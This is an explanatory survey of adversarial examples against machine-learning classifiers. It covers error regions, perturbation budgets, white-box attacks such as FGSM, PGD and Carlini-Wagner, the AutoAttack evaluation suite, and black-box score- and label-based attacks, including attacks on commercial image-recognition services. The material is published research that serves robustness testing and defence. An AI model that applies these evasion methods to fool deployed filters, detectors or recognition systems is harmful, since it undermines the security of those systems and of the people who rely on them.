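# Adversarial examples and the errors in learned functions that they exploit

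## Learned functions, their errors and what counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. The attacker usually starts from an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph, and adds a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that such changes could make an image-recognition network label pictures as ostriches when it had previously recognised them correctly. Adversarial examples concern security engineers because some people gain from fooling spam filters, malware detectors and face-recognition systems. Learning theorists are also concerned, since a network can score very well on ordinary tests and still compute the wrong function close to almost any input.

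Researchers studied adversarial examples before the term existed. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues observed that standard methods assume the data does not depend on the classifier, whereas spammers keep rewriting messages until they pass. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and asked how an attacker could learn enough about it to defeat it. Most filters at the time were linear. They added up a weight for each word and compared the sum with a threshold, so a spammer could move the sum across the threshold by misspelling incriminating words or inserting words typical of legitimate mail. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) count those doctored emails as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters, and object to dating the field from 2014, when attacks on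 deep networks began to draw wide attention. Szegedy and colleagues extended the attacks from linear filters to neural networks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) did so independently the same year, attacking detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was reposted in 2017.

### How a network learns from samples

Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Let x be an input, such as the list of pixel values of an image, and let f*(x) be its correct class. The mapping f* is the true function. For a task such as recognising animals in photographs, nobody can write down f*, and in practice the correct class is the one people would give.

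Engineers therefore work from samples. They collect inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their correct labels and choose a network architecture. Within that architecture, adjustable numbers called weights determine which function the network computes. An optimisation algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the samples are from the labels. The learned function f is the function the network computes with the final weights.

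Two quantities describe how good f is. Suppose that inputs come from a probability distribution D, and count every wrong answer as one error:

R(f) = probability, for x drawn from D, that f(x) ≠ f*(x)

R̂(f) = share of the n training samples on which f(xᵢ) ≠ f*(xᵢ)

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call R the population risk and R̂ the empirical risk in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, and define both for any loss. The developer wants a small R, but the training algorithm can use only R̂ because, as *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) notes, it must reduce the risk without access to the distribution.

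Developers estimate R by holding back some labelled samples and checking f on them after training. The share of correct answers, called the test accuracy, is a sound estimate of f's average performance but not of its performance on rare inputs. Suppose f is wrong on every input in some set, and D produces a member of that set once in a million draws. A test with 10,000 samples will miss the set 99 times out of 100, and including one member would lower the accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

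### The error region

The error region is the set of all inputs on which the learned function and the true function disagree:

E = {x : f(x) ≠ f*(x)}

The population risk R(f) is the probability that D assigns to E. It does not show where E lies or how hard E is to reach from an ordinary input.

A toy task illustrates the difference. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) analyses functions that take a string of random bits and return "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the true function requires bits 1 to 9 to be 1, but the learned function also requires bit 10 to be 1. The two disagree only when the first nine bits are 1 and the tenth is 0, which happens for one random string in 1,024, so the learned function is right 99.9% of the time. Yet an attacker who knows about the extra condition can move any string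 into the error region by setting its first ten bits, which means changing five bits on average. If the string already begins with ten 1s, changing the tenth is enough.

Real networks have far more complicated error regions, but the early papers describe something similar. Szegedy and colleagues write of low-probability "pockets" that optimisation finds but random sampling around an input rarely does. According to Biggio and colleagues, such regions exist because training barely constrains the function's values where samples are scarce.

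How does the learned function come to be wrong? Learning theory splits the population risk into three parts. Let g be the function with the lowest population risk among all those the architecture can compute, and h the one with the lowest empirical risk. Since the true function makes no errors, the risk of the trained network is

R(f) = R(g) + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(f) − R(h)]

R(g) is the approximation error, which arises because the model class may not contain the true function. For example, a straight line cannot separate the inside of a circle from the outside. R(h) − R(g) is the estimation or statistical error, which arises because a finite sample represents D imperfectly. R(f) − R(h) is the optimisation error, which remains when training stops before reaching the best fit. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) credits the optimisation term to Bottou and Bousquet, who introduced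 it for learning limited by computing power. Jiao and colleagues instead measure the optimisation error on the training samples, where it cannot be negative, and define the statistical error as the largest gap between R and R̂ over the model class. Under these definitions, the three errors give an upper bound on the expected risk rather than an exact sum, and the statistical error counts twice in that bound.

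Strictly speaking, "approximation error" means only the error due to the limits of the model class. Writers often use the phrase loosely for the whole difference between f and f*, and the distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who can use any point in the error region regardless of its cause. In the toy task the approximation error is zero, since the learner could have chosen the correct rule. The error comes from the training data, because a set of 500 strings has about a six-in-ten chance of containing no string that would expose the superfluous condition.

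All three parts are averages over D, however, so they can all be zero while an attack still works. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) constructs such a case. Suppose the first two bits of every string that D produces are equal. The true function copies either the first bit or the second, and the learner has to find out which. Samples from D cannot settle this, because both rules fit all the data perfectly, and whichever one the learner picks has zero population risk. If it picks the wrong one, flipping either of the two bits in any input from D produces an error. The paper proves that, for any learning method and any number of samples, the expected share of inputs within one flipped bit of an error is at least a half for at least one of the two possible true functions. The construction is artificial, but real data sets commonly contain two features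 that always agree in the data and that an attack can make disagree.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Everyone agrees that an adversarial example x′ lies close to an ordinary input x. Papers differ on what else must hold. Under the error-region definition, the answer at the new point must be wrong there:

f(x′) ≠ f*(x′)

Under the prediction-change definition it need only differ from the answer the network gave before:

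f(x′) ≠ f(x)

If f classifies x correctly, and x and x′ have the same correct class, the two conditions are equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this is nearly always the case in practice, because good classifiers are right about most inputs and tiny perturbations rarely change what an image shows.

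The two definitions can disagree even in the toy task. If the third bit of a string with ten leading 1s is flipped, both functions correctly switch from "yes" to "no". This is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition, but not under the error-region definition, because there is no error. Diochnos and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance under the error-region definition, though it may have many under the prediction-change definition. Gourdeau and colleagues give the extreme case of the parity function, whose output depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the right answer, so a flawless implementation would count as vulnerable at every input under the prediction-change definition.

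The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, with more serious consequences. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Classifiers trained to ignore small changes still labelled it a 3, so the new image was in the error region even though the prediction had not changed. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), could not move its answer from the correct label. They altered images within that limit, aiming to make them look like different digits. The classifier agreed with human readers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and on 12% (about chance) of those altered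 by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it covered inputs whose correct answer had changed. A limit of 0.4 is very large, and these results do not apply to perturbations that nobody can see.

The error-region definition is often hard to apply because it requires the correct label of x′, and usually nobody has labelled the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) cites this problem and adopts a third condition, f(x′) ≠ f*(x), which compares the new answer with the known label of the original input. Most robustness measurements do the same. Diochnos and colleagues accept such substitutes for estimating robustness but keep the error region as the definition. This seems right, since the substitute is trustworthy as long as the perturbation is too small to change the correct label.

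### The perturbation budget and robust accuracy

"Too small" needs a measure. Write the perturbed input as x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, a list of numbers δ₁, δ₂, … to be added to the pixel values. Two norms, or measures of length, dominate the literature:

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value, so a limit on it still allows every value to change at once. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so a large change to a few values can have the same L2 norm as a slight change to all of them. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm allowed. A common choice for colour images is ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range.

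A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the norm used to measure perturbations. In a 32×32 color image, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by the full L∞ limit of 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a smaller L2 length of 1, but the change is about 32 times the L∞ limit.

Neither norm matches human vision well. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and compared the result with the original photograph plus random noise of the same L2 length. They also prove that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Applications outside vision need different limits. A spammer can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning,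 and Biggio and colleagues note that removing content from a malicious PDF file is not feasible, so the attacker mainly has to add content.

Once a norm and a budget are fixed, two measures of accuracy follow:

clean accuracy = probability that f(x) = f*(x)

robust accuracy = probability that f(x + δ) = f*(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is within any budget. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small image can take up to 17 settings, which allows as many as 17 to the power 3,072 different images, too many to check. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for a perturbation δ that causes an error. If a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly and the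 attack succeeds on 50 of those 95, the network's robust accuracy on the test set is at most 45%. A better attack may lower that figure, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the output for a given input, gives a lower bound.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce the answer the attacker chose beforehand, for example that a stop sign is a speed-limit sign. Some security papers use the words differently. Biggio and Roli, for example, reserve "targeted" for attacks aimed at a specific set of samples, such as those that affect one user.

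In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network completely, including its architecture and weights. Few real attackers know this much. According to the taxonomy of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the main purpose of the assumption is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most choose inputs and see the network's outputs, which may include a confidence score for each class or only the final label. Attacks that fall between white-box and black-box are called grey-box attacks. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Someone trying to fool an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

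An adversarial example alters only the input to a finished system, whatever the attacker knows about that system. Security researchers call this evasion. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or changes training samples, and model poisoning alters the model's weights. Both kinds of poisoning add new errors to the learned function, whereas evasion searches for errors that training left behind. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts attacks on AI into eleven types by technical method. It lists evasion separately from both kinds of poisoning, from Rowhammer (a hardware attack that flips bits in a computer's memory) and from prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model processes. Prompt injection is the most similar to evasion, because it also reaches a finished model through its input. But an injected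 instruction is ordinary language and works because the model follows its meaning, whereas the pixel changes that make a model label a picture "ostrich" mean nothing to a human reader.

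## Finding the errors with full access to the network

An attacker who has a network's weights does not need to guess which pixels to change. The calculation is simplest for linear classifiers such as the early spam filters, whose answer depends only on the sign of a weighted sum plus a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A perturbation δ changes this score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε. The terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise each one separately. The most that wᵢδᵢ can contribute is ε|wᵢ|, which takes a change of +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation, and the shift it produces, are therefore

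δ = ε · sign(w)

shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, the largest possible shift in the score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical shift would be √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every value by the same amount and look equally faint, but the calculated one moves the score 55 times as far. This is why a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a much weaker attack.

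### From weights to gradients

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel. It does have an input gradient, which serves the same purpose. Let L(x, y) be the loss when the network receives the image x and the correct label is y. The input gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value rises. Developers already use an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how the loss depends on the weights, and the same algorithm gives the input gradient in one pass forwards through the network and one pass back. For a small perturbation,

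L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ

The right-hand side is a linear score in δ, with the gradient in the place of the weights.

The first attack on deep image classifiers used gradients inside a slow, general-purpose optimiser. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that would produce a label l of their choice:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with all pixel values between 0 and 1

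An optimiser cannot easily use the condition f(x + δ) = l, because an image either meets it or fails it, and the condition doesn't measure how close a failed image came. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" replaced the condition with the loss for the label l and minimised c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l). It repeated the search with different values of the constant c to find the closest image that the network labelled l.

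The search found an adversarial example for every image tested. One network with two hidden layers was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 pixels, and misread only 1.54% of the test digits. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every digit in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those digits, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3%. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, an average distortion of about 0.0065 was enough to cause errors.

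Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the linear approximation as if it were exact and maximises it within an L∞ budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. To obtain a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes a version that moves along the gradient itself, divided by its L2 norm.

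With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier (a linear model with one score per digit) misclassified 99.9% of the digits altered by the single step. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and people can read the altered digits easily even with a budget of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

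### Many small steps

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may be quite different a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem without any linear approximation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

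PGD approaches the maximum by repeating one update, where x(t) is the image after t steps:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y)) ]

Inside the brackets is an FGSM step with a small step size α. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. Four steps upwards bring the pixel to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can come down again, which a single FGSM step does not allow. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" in its name comes from treating this as descending the negative loss.)

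Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the budget rather than from the image, and may restart several times and keep the best result. They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

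PGD may not find the true maximum. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, points from which every small move lowers the loss, and a gradient attack can get stuck at any of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this, the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist.

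### The smallest perturbation that works

PGD takes a budget and does as much damage as it can within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the earlier problem of finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · gap(x + δ)

gap(x′) = the highest logit of any class other than t, minus the logit of t, or 0 if that is negative

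Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of t is positive while another class scores higher than t, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. The first term of the objective keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the image towards the label t.

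Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss used in earlier attacks, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. They attributed the poor results to penalties whose slope changes greatly during the search. One penalty's slope rose from about a millionth near the original image to about a half near the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search was roughly a million times too large for the rest of it, so the size of the perturbation had almost no effect on the search. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

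Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, so Carlini and Wagner write each value of the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and search over v, which can be any number. They choose c by repeatedly halving an interval, looking for the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. Because the changes are often smaller than the smallest colour step an image file can store, they round each pixel to a value the file can store before checking whether the attack succeeded.

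They tested the attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with randomly chosen target labels. FGSM reached the target for 2% of images and its multi-step version for 99%. The L2 attack succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of length 0.96. An Inception image has 268,203 values, so a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, would change each value by about half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. A separate version for the L∞ norm could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

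An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation takes longer than PGD with a fixed budget, but it gives a distance for every image. A tester can then get an upper bound on robust accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose distance exceeds that budget.

### Are networks too linear?

The success of FGSM led Goodfellow and colleagues to argue that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Engineers build networks from linear or nearly linear units because such units are easy to train, and a linear function of thousands of inputs can add many tiny changes into a large one, as in the calculation above. They thought the earlier picture of adversarial examples as scattered pockets was wrong. Szegedy and colleagues had compared them to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the real numbers practically never hits, although there is one arbitrarily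 close to every real number.

Experiments support the view that networks respond almost linearly to adversarial perturbations. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits followed nearly straight segments, and the network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches of the line. Carlini and Wagner found similarly that, between an image and the adversarial example their own attack produced, the target's logit rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

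Transfer between networks also fits the linear account better than the pocket account. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for the first fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, but the rate rose to 43% when they lengthened the perturbations to size 0.1 without changing their direction. Random noise of that size fooled it 2.7% of the time. If errors lay in isolated pockets, moving further in the same direction should not help against a network trained on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues add that networks that learn similar functions should make similar mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The maxout network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to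 inputs near certain stored points.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument from many dimensions counts the larger shift that an attacker can cause with more inputs but ignores the larger score that the attacker has to overcome. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, the ratio of shift to score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gives more than fifty times as many inputs, and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifiers looked equally strong.

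They also constructed two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and gave all the pixels on the right about the same weight. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black towards white, which also changes the correct answer.

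The objection about ratios is sound, but the number of dimensions still matters. Suppose that each of 3,072 inputs lies on average 0.02 to one side of a neutral value in one class and 0.02 to the other side in the other class, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.5. A single input then provides almost no information about the class. The linear classifier with weights of ±0.01, each with the appropriate sign, still gets about 98.7% of cases right, because the random variation largely cancels in the sum. A perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, is larger than the average offset of 0.02, and it cuts the accuracy to about 10%. With 100 such inputs, the ratio between perturbation and offset would be the same, but the classifier would be right only 66% of the time even without an attack, too rarely for anyone to deploy it. With many dimensions, a classifier can be accurate while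 relying on inputs whose individual signals are weaker than the attack.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose a classifier receives two inputs. The first is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, and the second always lies within 0.001 of zero. The classifier could sensibly compare the first input with 0.5, and an attacker would then have to change that input by 0.5 to fool it. Now suppose the classifier adds 100 times the second input to the first before making the comparison. On real data this changes the sum by at most 0.1, so every answer remains correct, but an attacker can now cross the boundary by changing the second input by about 0.005. The boundary has tilted until it lies almost alongside the data. Tanay and Griffin prove that any linear boundary can tilt like this with little or no loss of accuracy if the data have such directions.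 In one of their calculations, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin's experiments with 3s and 7s suggest that a boundary tilts because of overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training samples. The less they penalised large weights, the more the boundary tilted and the smaller the adversarial perturbations became. With the weakest penalties, the classifier also made more errors on new digits, and the perturbations looked faint and noisy, like those for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have a nonlinear form of the same problem.

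The tilt is well supported for linear classifiers, but overfitting seems too narrow a cause. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the pixels before training, a common preparatory step, the boundary tilted further than in any run without rescaling, yet the classifier's error rate on new digits was only 1.2%. Overfitting is also hard to reconcile with transfer, as Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out, because there is no reason to expect two networks that fit different accidental patterns to make the same mistakes.

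Later measurements show that the linear picture is only approximate for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along a line through its input space. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed many pieces, significantly more than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this contradicts the assumption of a linear neighbourhood around each image. The result is still consistent with Carlini and Wagner's correlations, since a line made of many short segments can be nearly straight overall. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match with the gradient grew worse as the budget increased. Approximate linearity therefore accounts well for how little computation an attacker needs to find errors, but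 it does not settle why training leaves the boundary so close to the data.

### One pattern for many images

In a linear classifier, the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so an attacker can reuse it on any image. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They added a single pattern, the signs of the model's weights, to the digits of one class and subtracted it from those of the other. At ε = 0.25 the error rate rose to 99%.

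A universal perturbation goes a step further. It is one fixed pattern δ that makes a network misclassify most images, whatever they show. An attacker can compute it from a sample of n images by maximising their average loss:

maximise (1/n) · [L(x₁ + δ, y₁) + … + L(xₙ + δ, yₙ)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An attacker can adapt PGD to find one pattern that fools a network on many images, by using the gradients of many images at each step to update the shared pattern. Against a linear classifier with two equally common classes, such a pattern can succeed on only about half of the images, because it moves all scores in the same direction. With 1,000 classes, a pattern that pushes every image towards one class could fool a network on all images except those that belong to that class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that shared patterns can fool deep networks trained on photographs, including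 on images the attacker did not use to compute the patterns.

A universal perturbation usually has to be larger than one made for a single image, because the same pattern must work on many images. But the attacker needs to compute it only once and can then add it to new images without running the network again. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected perturbations to carry over between images, because they thought the direction of a perturbation matters more than the image it is added to.

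### AutoAttack

Anyone testing a network with PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is, and inventors often test their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. It counts an image as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

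Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

The first version of APGD maximises the cross-entropy loss, which has a weakness. If a developer multiplies all of a network's logits by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the leading class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although every adversarial example is still there. The second version uses a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

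DLR(x, y) = −(logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Any common factor cancels in the division. AutoAttack uses a slightly modified form that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest successful perturbation by treating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes within the budget, keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 tries.

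Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks illustrate the value of the mixture. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly, with a budget of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Test | Network of Mądry and colleagues | A defence from 2019 | A defence from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
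| APGD, logits ratio | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Reported by the inventors | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |

On the network from 2019, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every pixel, and the first attack had almost no effect. On the network from 2020, FAB did not find a single adversarial example, while random search did better than both versions of APGD. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues holds reasonably well for their own network, where the four attacks together lowered the reported figure by only three points. It fails for networks whose gradients carry little information, a problem that also caused many published defences to fail.

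Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and by more than thirty for eight. For the one remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from 180 restarts of PGD.

AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it made results comparable. Anyone can run it with moderate computing power, and two groups that test the same network should get nearly the same number. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test, since an attack designed against a specific defence may do better.

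The same attack can give different results depending on how it is implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, giving each the same number of passes through the network. They scored each one by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved, across all perturbation budgets. APGD, one of the strongest attacks, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

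## Attacks without access to the network's weights

Most of the attacks described so far need the input gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the network's weights. Companies that offer a model over the internet keep the weights on their own servers, so customers see only the model's answers. If those answers include a score for every class, an attacker can measure how the scores respond to small changes to the input. If the answers give only a label, the attacker can still trace where the label changes. Someone who cannot query the target can attack a similar network and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the target.

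### Using the scores

The most direct method is to measure the gradient instead of calculating it. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowers it by the same amount, and works out the loss from the scores each time. The difference divided by 2h approximates the slope for that value. A 32×32 colour image needs 6,144 queries for one gradient, and an image with 268,203 values, such as Carlini and Wagner attacked, needs more than half a million. Attackers therefore change all the values at once in a random direction u, and average over many such directions:

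gradient ≈ average of u · [L(x + hu, y) − L(x − hu, y)] / 2h

Directions in which the loss rises steeply get more weight, so the average points roughly in the direction of the gradient. The first attacks of this kind still needed a great many queries for images, and later ones reduced the number by searching a smaller set of coarse patterns.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use the gradient at all. The attack, which Croce and Hein later included in AutoAttack, first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly shifts the red, green and blue values up or down by ε, the largest change allowed. At each step, it then picks a square at a random position, sets every value inside it to the original plus or minus ε, with one random sign per colour, and queries the network. It keeps the change if this narrows the gap between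 the score of the correct class and the highest other score, and discards it otherwise. The squares begin at about 5% of the image's area and shrink as the search continues.

The square shape matters because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, and a square covers more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. Against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels over the image.

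In tests on three undefended ImageNet networks, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images. Its successes took between 31 and 197 queries on average, depending on the network. Bandits, an earlier attack that estimates gradients, failed on 1.4% to 3.4% of the images and took between 394 and 957 queries. On one network, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the random stripes it starts with were enough for at least half of the images.

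Defended networks take far more queries to attack. On two MNIST networks trained to resist attacks, Square Attack came within 0.12 percentage points of the best white-box result for one and beat it for the other. But it ran 50 times per image with up to 20,000 queries per run, or as many as a million queries per image.

### Using only the label

A network's label stays the same under almost every small change to an image, so an attacker who starts from the original usually learns nothing by changing it slightly. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) started from an image that the network already labels differently from the original, and moved it towards the original. The starting image can be random pixels for an untargeted attack, and is a real picture of the target class for a targeted one.

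In each step of the Boundary Attack, the attacker first makes a small random move sideways, keeping the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image slightly closer to the original and checks again. The attacker undoes any move that brings back the correct label, so the image travels along the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too long and the attacker shortens them.

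In one run, the starting image was a Dalmatian and the original image was a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. The final perturbations on ResNet-50 were about as small as those of white-box attacks, but each took 1.2 million queries on average.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities, using only the top name that each returned. They show five altered images for each model but give no success rate. Most of these perturbations were at least a hundred times as long as those for the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

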